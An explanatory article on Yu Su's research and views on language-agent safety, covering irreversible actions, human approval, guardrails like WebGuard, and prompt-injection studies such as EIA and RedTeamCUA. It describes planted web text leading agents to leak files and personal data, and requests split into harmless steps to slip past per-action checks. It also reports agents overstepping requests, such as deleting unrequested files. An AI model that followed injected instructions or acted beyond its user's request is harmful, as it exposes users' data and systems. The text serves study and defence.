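# Yu Su on the risks and safety of autonomous agents

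## Why Su thinks language agents are both a major step and a serious risk

Yu Su is a computer scientist at The Ohio State University and chief executive of NeoCognition, a company that develops AI agents. An AI agent is a program that observes an environment, such as a website, and acts in it to reach a goal. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Su calls these agents language agents because they use language both to reason and to communicate while they act. Since 2023, he has argued that they are a major step for AI and that their risks are very serious.

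Su earned his first degree at Tsinghua University and his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to his homepage, *Yu Su*, he joined Microsoft Semantic Machines, a group working on conversational AI, in October 2018 and started at Ohio State in January 2020. He co-directs the university's natural language processing group. In 2023 he and seven co-authors released Mind2Web, a dataset of more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites for testing web agents. Two of those co-authors, Xiang Deng and Yu Gu, founded NeoCognition with him, according to AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Yu Su*. In April 2026 NeoCognition (2026) announced $40 million in seed funding. Su now has a financial stake in building agents that customers will trust, though most of his public remarks on risk predate the company's launch.

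### An old idea with a new capability

Su made the general argument alone in a long essay, *Language agents*, in September 2023. Su starts by conceding that agents are nothing new. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and students learn the idea in their first AI course. But the public mood had changed. Auto-GPT, an experimental open-source agent with many known faults, had received over 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within four months. Su wanted to know what, if anything, set such programs apart from earlier agents.

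Su says language agents use language for thought as well as for communication. Communication is the more familiar use, and Su considers it the main reason for ChatGPT's success, since he thinks the underlying model's core abilities were probably not much better than those of earlier models.

Su's argument depends more on the thought half. A language agent can write out its intermediate steps in words, and words can describe almost anything it observes, so it can combine information from sources that no programmer connected in advance. Su's example is a user who asks how their weekly average sleep has changed over six months. The agent fetches the raw records from a database, writes and runs a short program to compute the averages, and draws a chart. Previously, a person would have had to connect those tools by hand. Su granted that the agents of 2023 were very unstable at this kind of task,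 but he considered the mere possibility already a significant advance.

Su explains why language matters by comparing animals with humans. Mice learn mazes, pigs can learn to play a video game, and even worms show long-term learning. Infants reason about physical objects before they can speak, so thought does not require language. But language lets people consider what might have happened, keep a passing thought in mind long enough to examine it, and pass knowledge down over generations. Su likens earlier AI agents to animals because they could master a fixed task, such as an Atari game, through repeated training. He thinks language agents are beginning to show the broader and quicker competence that came with human language.

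This analogy gives a reason to expect a large jump in ability, but it doesn't show how large. Su himself points out an important difference, which is that people learn largely from first-person experience, by intervening in the world and seeing what happens, while an LLM learns from text that other people wrote. He compares this to learning about the world in the third person, and suspects it is orders of magnitude less efficient.

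A critic could go further and say that a system with only text does not understand what its words refer to, so its "thought" is a poor guide to action. Su used to hold a similar view, but in the essay he leans towards what he calls the textual twin world theory. An LLM may have learned a web of connected concepts, such as that an apple is a round fruit with red, green or yellow skin and that red is a color in the visible spectrum. If the web is dense enough, its structure may match that of the physical world closely enough to determine what "apple" means. Su offers this as a possibility and excludes skills such as riding a bicycle. The argument that language agents are a major step does not strictly depend on the theory, since an agent that books the right flight is useful whether or not it understands its words. The theory matters more for deciding how far to trust an agent in situations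 that its training text did not cover.

### Three generations of agents

Su developed the comparison in a 2024 talk, *A holistic and critical look at language agents*. In it, he treats producing text as a kind of action. A language agent acts on an internal environment, its own inner monologue, before it acts on the external one, and reviewing its earlier reasoning is another internal action. The agent does this in order to act better. Su also compares language agents with two earlier generations: logical agents, which derive their decisions from facts and rules written by people, and neural agents, which learn a task by adjusting the parameters of a neural network.

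| | Logical agent | Neural agent | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness (how much of the world it can represent) | Low: only what its logical language can state | Medium: anything a fairly small network can encode | High: almost anything, especially what words can express |
| Reasoning | Logical inference: sound, explicit, rigid | Inference in the network's parameters: random in part, implicit, rigid | Inference in language: fuzzy, semi-explicit, flexible |
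| Adaptivity (how readily it takes on new tasks) | Low: people must curate its knowledge | Medium: learns from data but needs a lot of it | High: starts with what the LLM already knows, and can use language |

The ratings are Su's judgement, not measurements, and they do not favor the language agent in every row. A logical agent's reasoning is sound, meaning that true premises never lead it to a false conclusion, and a language agent offers no such guarantee. This may be tolerable in a system that only answers questions, but if the system acts, nobody can prove in advance that it will never take a given step. *LLM_log #020*, datahacker.rs' third-party write-up of a lecture Su gave at UC Berkeley in spring 2025, replies that the world is itself fuzzy and that rigid systems are sound only because they leave most of it out. That seems right as an explanation of why logical agents stayed narrow,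 but language agents still lack the guarantee.

People can read some of a language agent's reasoning, which gives it one safety advantage over a neural agent. But "semi-explicit" is an apt term, because the agent may not write down all its reasoning. The Berkeley lecture also covered *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, a 2024 paper that Su wrote with Boshi Wang, Xiang Yue and Huan Sun. They trained small models on artificial facts and found that, after very long training, the models could combine two facts and produce the answer directly, with no written steps.

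### Why the old problems remain

By 2024 opinion on agents had split. Su's slides quote Bill Gates calling them the biggest revolution in computing since people stopped typing commands, alongside the sceptics' complaint that they are thin wrappers around LLMs. Su traces the disagreement to two views of agents. On what he calls the LLM-first view, "we make an LLM into an agent." The work is then mostly writing prompts and building software around the model, and the complaint about wrappers is close to the truth. On the agent-first view, which Su prefers, an AI agent integrates an LLM so that it can reason and communicate in language. It still faces the difficulties that agents have always faced, including perception, reasoning and planning.

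Planning shows why. To plan is to choose a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal, and for that an agent needs some idea of what each action will do. Researchers call the part that supplies this a world model. Su writes it as a function

$$\hat{T}: S \times A \to S$$

which takes a current state from the set *S* and an action from the set *A* and returns a prediction of the next state. An agent that uses such a function to simulate several actions before carrying out any of them is doing model-based planning. Fluent language does not by itself give an agent an accurate world model. An LLM has read a great deal about how websites behave, so it is a promising new source of predictions, but the predictions can be wrong and the problem of making good ones is the same as before.

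Su's own group found some evidence for this. In 2024 it built a web agent that worked from screenshots alone, with a new component for finding the right button or field on the screen. Su reports that most of the remaining errors came from planning. This is what we would expect if the agent-first view is right, though it may not hold for later models.

In the same slides, Su doubts that agents can become good generalists merely by imitating recorded demonstrations. He thinks they will have to explore and learn by trial and error, and he names safety as one of the obstacles. Errors are harmless in a simulated game, but an agent that makes a mistake on a live website may place an order.

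### What could go wrong

Su meant his 2023 essay to be short, so he covered risk briefly in a closing section of what he called high-level thoughts, along with embodiment (agents with bodies, such as robots) and groups of interacting agents. He writes that language agents inherit the risks of LLMs, such as bias, fairness, hallucination (confident false statements), privacy and transparency. They also amplify some existing risks, such as job loss, and bring risks of their own, of which he names only irreversible actions. These actions change something outside the agent and can't be undone, or can be undone only with real difficulty. Su uses the broader term "state-changing" for tools that have any effect outside the agent, such as sending an email.

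He does not rank these risks or estimate how likely they are. The groups are also less distinct than they appear in the list, because the ability to act may make nearly every risk on it worse. A reader can still catch a fact that a chatbot invents, but an agent may act on an invented fact before anyone checks it, so an inherited fault can cause an irreversible action. Similarly, an agent that fills in forms can pass on personal information as well as repeat it.

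Su's hopes for language agents also depend on their ability to act. He writes that most of their truly transformative uses involve connecting them to real environments, and he looks forward to everyone having a personal assistant that takes over the tedious parts of work and life. He considers the risks serious because agents extend the power of LLMs "to act in the real world, autonomously." The hopes and risks overlap almost completely in the case of jobs, since the tedious task that one person is glad to hand over may be another person's living. An agent that could only read and advise would avoid much of the danger, but it would also lack much of what Su values in the technology. Because he is unwilling to give up agents' ability to act, his position commits him to making their actions safer.

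Su calls himself "conservatively optimistic" that people will manage to tame these agents. But he says it is of the utmost importance to fully understand and mitigate the risks, and that developers must be extremely cautious and take deliberate measures before they deploy agents that can act in the real world. His confidence that agents will become more robust depends on human collaboration and oversight. He does not specify how safe an agent must be, so an outsider could not use the essay to decide whether a particular product was ready for release.

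His essay and later research suggest some possible measures. One is human approval, where the agent stops and a person accepts, rejects or changes its proposed action. Another is a guardrail, a separate check that judges a proposed action before the agent carries it out. The usual test of a guardrail is its recall, the share of risky actions it catches. A third is model-based planning, since an agent that foresees a bad outcome can choose a different action.

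Su says researchers, practitioners, regulators and the public should all do this work, which he calls distributed and multidisciplinary. However, he does not divide it among them or say who is responsible for a failure. If a company releases an agent too early, the essay gives no reason to blame the company more than the regulator that allowed it. Su himself now belongs to two of the four groups, as a researcher and as the head of a company.

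### Later statements

In the 2024 slides Su repeated the list of risks almost word for word, but where the essay had said that agents bring "some" risks of their own, he now wrote "many new ones." He added that research on agent safety lagged far behind the development and deployment of agents. A few months later the funder Schmidt Sciences took a similar view of AI safety in general, calling research on the safety properties of AI systems essential yet underfunded in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). Neither statement measures the shortfall, and researchers and funders have an interest in saying that their field needs more work or money.

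The evolutionary comparison also became more worried that year. In November 2024, Su, Diyi Yang, Shunyu Yao and Tao Yu gave a tutorial at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. In the abstract of *Language Agents*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2024) write that AI may be following an evolutionary path similar to that of biological intelligence, and call this "remarkable and concerning at the same time." The essay had warned about what agents might do, while the abstract calls the path itself concerning and doesn't explain why. All four presenters share authorship of that sentence, and Yang, not Su, presented the part on safety. The schedule they posted gave 35 minutes of the three-and-a-half-hour afternoon to safety, multi-agent systems and social impact together.

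Attackers had a larger place in Su's 2025 Berkeley lecture than in the 2023 essay, which mentioned that malicious tools could easily deceive an LLM but did not include attackers in its list of risks. According to two third-party sets of notes on the lecture, by datahacker.rs and mig217, Su sorted safety risks by origin. Endogenous risks come from the agent's own incompetence, as when it takes a harmful irreversible action by mistake. Exogenous risks come from outside and include prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. Both sets of notes also include Su's warning that a web agent is open to attack from potentially the whole internet. The description of safety as "the most pressing concern" appears only in the datahacker.rs notes, so the phrase may be the note-taker's.

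Su's research funding moved in the same direction. One of the first projects in the Schmidt Sciences program is a virtual environment for attacking and defending computer-use agents, which are language agents that operate websites and programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Huan Sun leads it, with Su and Zhiqiang Lin as collaborators, according to Ohio State's announcement, TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight*. Su is also the principal investigator of an NSF CAREER award for a general web agent, which runs from September 2025 to August 2030. The abstract, reproduced in full by the grant database FindGrants, lists safety among the gaps in existing research. It also proposes a "safety control plane" to support continual learning, in which a deployed agent keeps learning by turning experience into something it can reuse. In 2026 Su has spoken mainly about agents that become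 expert in this way, but this does not amount to a retraction of the 2023 warning.

Su appears to have made no public statement on whether AI could take over from humanity or cause its extinction. The essay, the slides and the tutorial abstract do not mention either possibility, though he may have signed an open letter that does. When he writes of taming "seemingly wild" agents, he means automation tools that people choose to deploy, and existing agents could already cause the harms he names. His silence on the larger dangers is weak evidence of his views, and is not enough to show that he expects a catastrophe or dismisses the idea.

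## Irreversible actions, human approval and planning by simulation

### Tools that read and tools that change things

In his 2023 essay, Su contrasts state-changing tools with read-only ones, such as a calculator, which return information without changing the world. An agent that misuses a read-only tool may take in false information, which may or may not mislead its later reasoning, a risk Su calls moderate. Misusing a state-changing tool can do immediate harm. In his example, an agent mishears a colleague's name, "Sara", as "Satya" and sends a meeting invitation to the company's chief executive.

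Some state-changing actions are reversible, and the invitation is partly so. The agent can cancel it and restore the calendar, but the chief executive may already have read it. Whether an action counts as reversible depends on which consequences people care about, because an undo button reverses only some of them.

In 2023 most researchers avoided the problem by giving agents read-only tools or by confining state-changing tools to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no harm. Su thought that no existing system used tools robustly enough for more than that, and he called proper human involvement "indispensable" for the safe use of state-changing tools. As a model, he cited a conversational assistant in Microsoft Outlook, built by his former employer Semantic Machines, that asked the user to confirm any action with side effects before taking it. A user who read a confirmation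 box with Satya's name in it would have had a chance to catch the mistake.

Su himself raised the main objection to human approval. Depending too much on the user "can quickly become a burden", and he knew of no good general solution. He has since co-authored two projects relevant to this problem. WebDreamer has the agent simulate the results of an action before taking it, and WebGuard tries to identify the actions that the agent should ask the user about.

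### Simulating before acting

Su conceived WebDreamer with Yu Gu, lead author of *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares WebDreamer with two other ways for a web agent to choose its actions. A reactive agent does whatever looks best on the current page, which is fast but short-sighted. A tree-search agent tries several routes on the site itself, backs out of the bad ones and keeps the best. Researchers can make this work on a test site by resetting it and replaying the earlier clicks. They can't reset Amazon, where an exploring agent might submit an order, create an account or change privacy settings. WebDreamer uses model-based planning, which also compares several routes, but in simulation.

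The agent doesn't know how the website really gets from one state to the next (the transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S*), and it sees only an observation *o* of the state, such as a screenshot. WebDreamer therefore uses an LLM to approximate *T* by describing in words what an action will change on the page. At each step it runs the same loop:

1. An LLM proposes several actions and discards those that are clearly irrelevant.
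2. For each remaining action, an LLM simulates the result. It can also imagine a further action on the predicted page, and so look several steps ahead.
3. An LLM scores each simulated path as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages several such scores.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page that follows, and starts again.

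In symbols, if $A'_t$ is the set of actions that remain at step *t*, the agent chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A'_t} \text{score}(\text{sim}(o_t, a))$$

In his 2024 talk, Su worked through a request to go to a shop's "Data Storage" category and buy the cheapest 512GB disk. The agent considers three actions by simulating where each would lead. Clicking "Office Products" would lead to office electronics and then to printers, and scores 0.4. Clicking "Electronics" would lead to computers and accessories and then to a page that lists data storage, and scores 0.8. Typing "Disk" into the search box would bring up a list of products but scores only 0.1, perhaps because the user had asked for a particular category. The agent clicks "Electronics".

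None of these three actions could hurt anyone. The only irreversible action in the task is the purchase at the end, which the user asked for. Both the example and the benchmarks are about navigating websites. VisualWebArena has 233 tasks on three websites that the researchers host themselves. The other two benchmarks use real websites, with 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web and 104 from Mind2Web-Live, and tree search could not run on either. The WebDreamer results below use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the world model.

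| | Reactive | Tree search | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on VisualWebArena | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
| Success on Online-Mind2Web | 26.0% | – | 37.0% |
| Success on Mind2Web-Live | 20.2% | – | 25.0% |
| Real actions per shopping task | 4.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Seconds per shopping task | 88 | 786 | 179 |

The simulation seems responsible for the improvement over the reactive agent. When Gu and colleagues removed it and had the LLM score the proposed actions directly, most of the gain disappeared.

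But these tests measured only task success, not how many unwanted orders, deletions or messages the simulation prevented. In his slides, Su calls model-based planning "safer" than tree search, and in one respect it clearly is, because the agent takes fewer than half as many real actions and an imagined click can't place an order. Compared with the reactive agent, WebDreamer takes just as many real actions on the shopping tasks, so any gain in safety would have to come from choosing safer ones. But the scoring step rates only whether the simulated path makes progress on the user's request, so an action that finished the task and also signed the user up for a paid subscription could still get full marks. A developer could have the LLM deduct points for side effects, but Gu and colleagues didn't test this.

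### When the simulation is wrong

A separate team, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), had the same idea at about the same time in *Web Agents with World Models*. Their motivating example was an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable plane ticket. To test whether LLMs could predict what an action would do, they first gave four leading models a page and an action and asked which of two similar pages would come next. The models were right 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Chae and colleagues concluded that these LLMs had no world model, whereas WebDreamer relies on LLMs having one.

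I think the two results are compatible, because WebDreamer needs much less from its predictions.

A simulation only has to describe the outcomes well enough to rank the actions. In a ranking test by Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored the correct action highest, or tied for highest, on 81% of pages, but it did so on every page in only 52% of tasks. Better predictions would help. When Chae and colleagues told GPT-4o the true outcome of each action, its share of correct choices rose from 53% to 73%.

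Chae and colleagues also trained their own world model and sorted 50 of its faulty predictions by type. Of these, 42% included something invented, such as a product the shop doesn't sell, 26% were wrong about how part of the page worked, and 24% were correct but too vague. Vague predictions may matter more for safety than for task success. For example, "The order page will update" is true, but it leaves out that the customer can't cancel the order.

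Errors also build up as the agent looks further ahead. Gu and colleagues got their best results from simulating a single step. With two or three steps, the LLM began to imagine clicking on things that weren't on the predicted page, and all the routes started to look plausible. This seriously limits the use of simulation for irreversible actions, because the harm may come several steps after the click that makes it likely. A wrong prediction about a link wastes a click, but with a purchase, the agent discovers the error only after placing an order it can't undo by looking at the real page. LLMs have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so the error rates are out of date, but a better world model makes these mistakes rarer without eliminating them.

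### A guardrail that decides when to ask

WebGuard keeps the person involved and tries to ask them fewer questions. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, with Su as last author, sort an agent's possible actions by their consequences:

- **SAFE** actions have only trivial effects that the user can undo immediately, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
- **LOW** actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as logging out or adding an item to a cart.
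- **HIGH** actions have significant or irreversible consequences that may affect other people or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. Examples are sending an email, posting a public review and deleting an account.

Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each website looking for state-changing actions. They carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise tell how risky it was. The resulting dataset has 4,939 labelled actions on 193 websites. A guardrail model receives the page, the proposed action and the label definitions, and predicts the label before the agent acts. The user chooses whether the agent pauses at LOW or only at HIGH. If the user rejects an action, the agent looks for a safer one. Outlook's rule of confirming every side effect is roughly equivalent to pausing at LOW.

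Frontier models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 60% both on accuracy and on recall of HIGH actions. Zheng and colleagues then trained a small open model, with 7 billion parameters, on their examples, which raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and its recall from 20% to 76%.

A recall of 76% means that the guardrail misses 24 of every 100 high-risk actions. Zheng and colleagues say that even 95% would be intolerable for financial transactions or legal commitments, and that recall should approach 100%. The chance of a miss grows in longer tasks with more high-risk actions. If a task includes five and misses are independent, the guardrail will miss at least one about 75% of the time (1 − 0.76⁵). Recall was lower, at 67%, on social and entertainment websites, which the training data left out.

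Many of those 24 missed actions, however, would be emails or purchases that the user had requested, because the labels describe what an action does regardless of whether the user wanted it. For the same reason, even a perfect guardrail would keep interrupting people about things they had just asked for. False alarms add to the interruptions. Some models flagged the intermediate steps of a passport application, although nothing happens until the agent submits it, and others flagged a "Checkout" button that would not necessarily place an order. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to a poor understanding of how actions affect websites. They suggest adding a stronger world model and cite WebDreamer, so the two projects may work best together.

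### How often to ask a person

The best recent evidence on human approval comes from coding agents, which can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. The AI company Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) it gives a figure of 97%. These rates alone don't show that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

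In a more telling experiment, which Anthropic commissioned, researchers replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers caught it, while an automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and careful users may do better than the testers, who were working on an artificial project with nothing of their own at stake. But the testers also got worse over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The artificial setting can't easily explain that decline, because it was the same throughout.

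People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of everyday tasks. The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the request. They may have done better because the prompts were in plain language and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

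Yan had another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they usually agreed. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, and they had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, so the comparison is imperfect.

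Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because many approval prompts give people little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the proposed action may not contain the information a person needs. People seem more willing to object when the question is broader. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

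One response is to keep asking users for approval but make the important requests stand out, which is close to WebGuard's approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. It also cautions against software that learns from past approvals, since a user who keeps agreeing may simply be tired.

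AI companies have gone further and given most of these decisions to another model. Anthropic introduced its version in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and began making it the default in August. OpenAI did something similar for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex now stops for human approval about 200 times less often. In their illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a sandbox and need no review. The reviewing model judges the other 720, and only three end with a question to the user.

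These reviewers have a recall problem too. OpenAI's missed 9.7% of artificial cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, and Anthropic's missed 17% of 52 real ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. WebGuard's labels would not help with this error because they don't record what the user wanted.

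Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions, so auto mode may not have caused the difference. Agents are also improving. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorized transactions or lose data, but gives no rates. If dangerous requests become rarer, human reviewers may grow even more used to clicking "approve".

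Human approval is still used, especially outside coding. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes an early computer-use agent that asked for confirmation before critical actions. In Codex, requests to use an app through the screen still go to the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

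The evidence weakens the case for Outlook's rule of confirming every side effect more than it weakens Su's broader claim that people must be involved. It also strengthens his objection, because too many questions make people less careful as well as annoyed. But asking less often may not be enough. Anthropic's testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue had much time to set in.

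## Manipulation through web content and the leaking of private data

An agent that always understood its user correctly could still do harm, because on the web it also reads text from strangers. Some of them may write text intended to take control of the agent, an attack called prompt injection. The attack works because, at each step, the LLM receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has just read as one long input sequence. Developers can label these parts and train the model to prioritize the user's instructions, but the model still has to determine which instructions to follow. LLMs can't do this reliably, according to *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025), which Su co-authored.

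Agents sometimes need to follow instructions on web pages, so telling them to ignore all such instructions would not solve the problem. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program from an online guide wants it to follow the guide. The agent has to carry out the real steps and refuse any that an attacker has added, and the two may look much alike.

### Believing what it reads

Su touched on this weakness in his 2023 essay, though he was writing about false information rather than planted instructions. He said that LLMs can be highly receptive to outside information that contradicts what they have learned, as long as it is coherent and convincing, and that they therefore "could be easily deceived by malicious tools."

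The evidence came from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, with Su as last author. They first asked a model a question without any help, such as who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, and recorded its answer (Demis Hassabis). Then they had ChatGPT write a coherent passage in support of another answer (Jeff Dean). They showed the model such passages and asked the question again. Their measure was

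$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

where $f_m$ counts how often the model kept its remembered answer and $f_c$ how often it switched to the conflicting one. On questions about well-known and obscure entities, GPT-4 kept its answer only 8.9% of the time when it saw two passages against it and none in favor. ChatGPT kept its answer 3.7% of the time. When the models saw one passage on each side, the figures rose to 65.4% and 43.0%, which Xie and colleagues describe as confirmation bias.

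Earlier studies had found that LLMs tended to keep their original answers when given text that contradicted them, but those studies had made the false passages by swapping a single name. This can leave a passage inconsistent and easy to distrust, as when it calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, for two reasons. The models were told to answer from the passage, so some of their apparent gullibility came from following instructions. GPT-4's answers from memory were also wrong on 48.7% of the questions before unsuitable ones were filtered out, so a model that rejected all contrary information would often have done worse. A second source helps, but an attacker may be able to plant several. When GPT-4 saw two passages that contradicted its answer and one that supported it, it kept its answer about half the time.

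### Twelve hypothetical attacks

Su also co-wrote *A Trembling House of Cards?* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on how people might exploit such weaknesses in agents. It divides an agent into three parts: perception, which takes in text, images and sound; the brain, which reasons, plans and remembers; and action, which covers tool use and, in a robot, physical movement. The paper describes 12 attacks on an imaginary assistant called ULTRON, two on perception, six on the brain and four on action.

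In the shopping example, a user asks ULTRON for cheap, comfortable T-shirts for the summer. A dishonest seller exaggerates a product's description, posts many fake reviews or hides a message in a product image. Fake reviews also fool people, but the hidden message affects only ULTRON because people can't see it. ULTRON then recommends a shirt that is worse or more expensive than the alternatives.

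Several of the other scenarios involve private data. In one, a web page prompts the agent for the user's password. In another, altered documentation for a search tool leads the agent to pass the user's browsing history to a third party. In a third, the agent receives a request to send out the user's address. The request might look suspicious as a whole, but the agent breaks it into opening the profile, finding the address and sending what it found, and each step looks harmless. This would be a problem for any guardrail that, like WebGuard, judges one action at a time.

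Mo and colleagues did not carry out any of these attacks. They argue that the scenarios are plausible by pointing to similar attacks on LLMs, so the paper is a guide to what researchers should test and does not show how often an attack would succeed. They call for understanding the risks thoroughly before language agents are widely deployed. Later that year, Su repeated the paper's main complaint in his slides, saying that safety research lagged behind deployment.

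### Personal data in web forms

Su has said very little about privacy on his own. The word appears once in the 2023 essay, in the list of risks that agents inherit from LLMs. The most direct experiment on it is *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024), written by colleagues of Su, including Huan Sun, but not by Su himself. The paper borrows his idea of state-changing actions, since an agent that types a phone number into a form may already have given the number away.

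They took real web pages from Mind2Web and added elements designed to make the agent enter personal information in the wrong place. The attacker didn't know what the user had asked for. They tested the attack on SeeAct, one of the best web agents of the time, across 177 steps, such as entering a recipient's name in a shop's order form. The most successful version obtained a specific piece of personal data in 70% of attempts.

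Getting the user's whole request was harder. The request could reveal, for example, that someone with a certain email address is flying from Columbus to Los Angeles on May 15th. The attack never got it when the added elements were invisible, because SeeAct chose its next action from a screenshot. When Liao and colleagues made the elements faintly visible, the success rate reached 16% with GPT-4V as the underlying model.

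After the leak, the agent continued its task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. A warning in the agent's instructions did not prevent the attack. Human approval might not have helped much either, because the user would expect the agent to enter a name in a field marked for names.

The 70% figure depends on the strong assumption that the attacker has already compromised the website, through a contaminated software library or a dishonest developer. Someone with that much control could probably also copy what human customers type into the genuine form. The 16% figure may therefore be a better measure of the new risk from agents, since a person who books a flight never types the whole request into the page.

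### Attacks through comments and messages

The attackers in *RedTeamCUA* can write only where any user can, such as in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file, and need no control over the website. Su is the sixth of the paper's eight authors, who include Sun and Zhiqiang Lin.

Liao and colleagues connected a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, to their own copies of three web services: a forum, a chat program and a file-sharing site. This let them study attacks that start on a web page and take effect on the user's computer, without putting real people at risk. The agent had to find instructions online and follow them, for instance to install software. They planted text meant to make the agent leak files, damage data or shut down services. Pairing each of nine user tasks with each of 24 harmful goals, in four variations, gave 864 cases.

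In the main test, each agent started at the page with the planted text and had three tries. An attack counts as successful in the table if it worked at least once. An attempt means the agent pursued the harmful goal, whether or not it finished.

| Agent | Attack succeeded | Agent attempted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 59.0% |
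| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 74.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 30.9% | 47.8% |
| Operator, user stops the attack when asked | 7.6% | 14.1% |

The gap between attempts and successes is largest for private data. GPT-4o tried to leak a file in 73% of the file-sharing cases and 88% of the forum cases, but no agent succeeded on either site because the agents lacked the skill to complete the task. In the chat program, where sending something takes fewer steps, leaks succeeded in 3% to 33% of cases, depending on the agent.

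The figure for OpenAI's Operator is low, at 7.6%, because Operator asks the user for confirmation and a detector pauses it at signs of an injection. This figure assumes that the user always makes the right decision when asked. A real user would probably do worse, since people readily approve dangerous commands. The detector seems to have mattered more than the routine confirmations. In a further test of 50 cases, the detector stopped Operator 30 times, while requests for permission stopped it three times.

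In that further test the agents also had to find their own way to the planted text. Newer agents were better at this, which at first made them more dangerous. The attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50% of cases, against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60% and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 83%. These rates are not typical, because Liao and colleagues chose the 50 cases from those that had worked best before. But they support the worry that an agent's incompetence had been protecting its user. The rate fell back to 50% with Claude Opus 4.6, which recognized the injection in 25 cases and followed it in the other 25.

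Liao and colleagues tried four additional defenses on the same cases, and none was adequate. The better of two detection tools caught only 30% of the injections. About half the attacks still succeeded against two of the agents when their instructions included a warning, and about half succeeded against a model that Meta had trained specifically to resist them.

Schmidt Sciences helped fund this work, probably through the award for computer-use agents that Sun leads. The project builds on earlier attack research, including EIA, according to Schmidt Sciences' profile *Huan Sun*. Its virtual environment for testing and defending agents will resemble the internet and its applications, according to the organization's profile of Su. *RedTeamCUA* already does much of this testing, but its results give little reason to think that defending agents will be easy.

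### How well agents resisted in 2026

A model can look very safe or very unsafe depending on the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which Claude Opus 4.5, which did so badly in the 50 hard cases, was the most resistant of 13 models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% against Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model. These rates include all the attackers' failed drafts, and most attacks counted as successes only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of them. But participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

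Even a 0.5% success rate could be enough for an attacker who reaches many agents. If 10,000 agents read the same planted text, the attacker gains control of 50 at that rate.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on its type. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's own tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model worked through a graphical interface, as computer-use agents do, an attacker broke through within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases, even with safeguards on.

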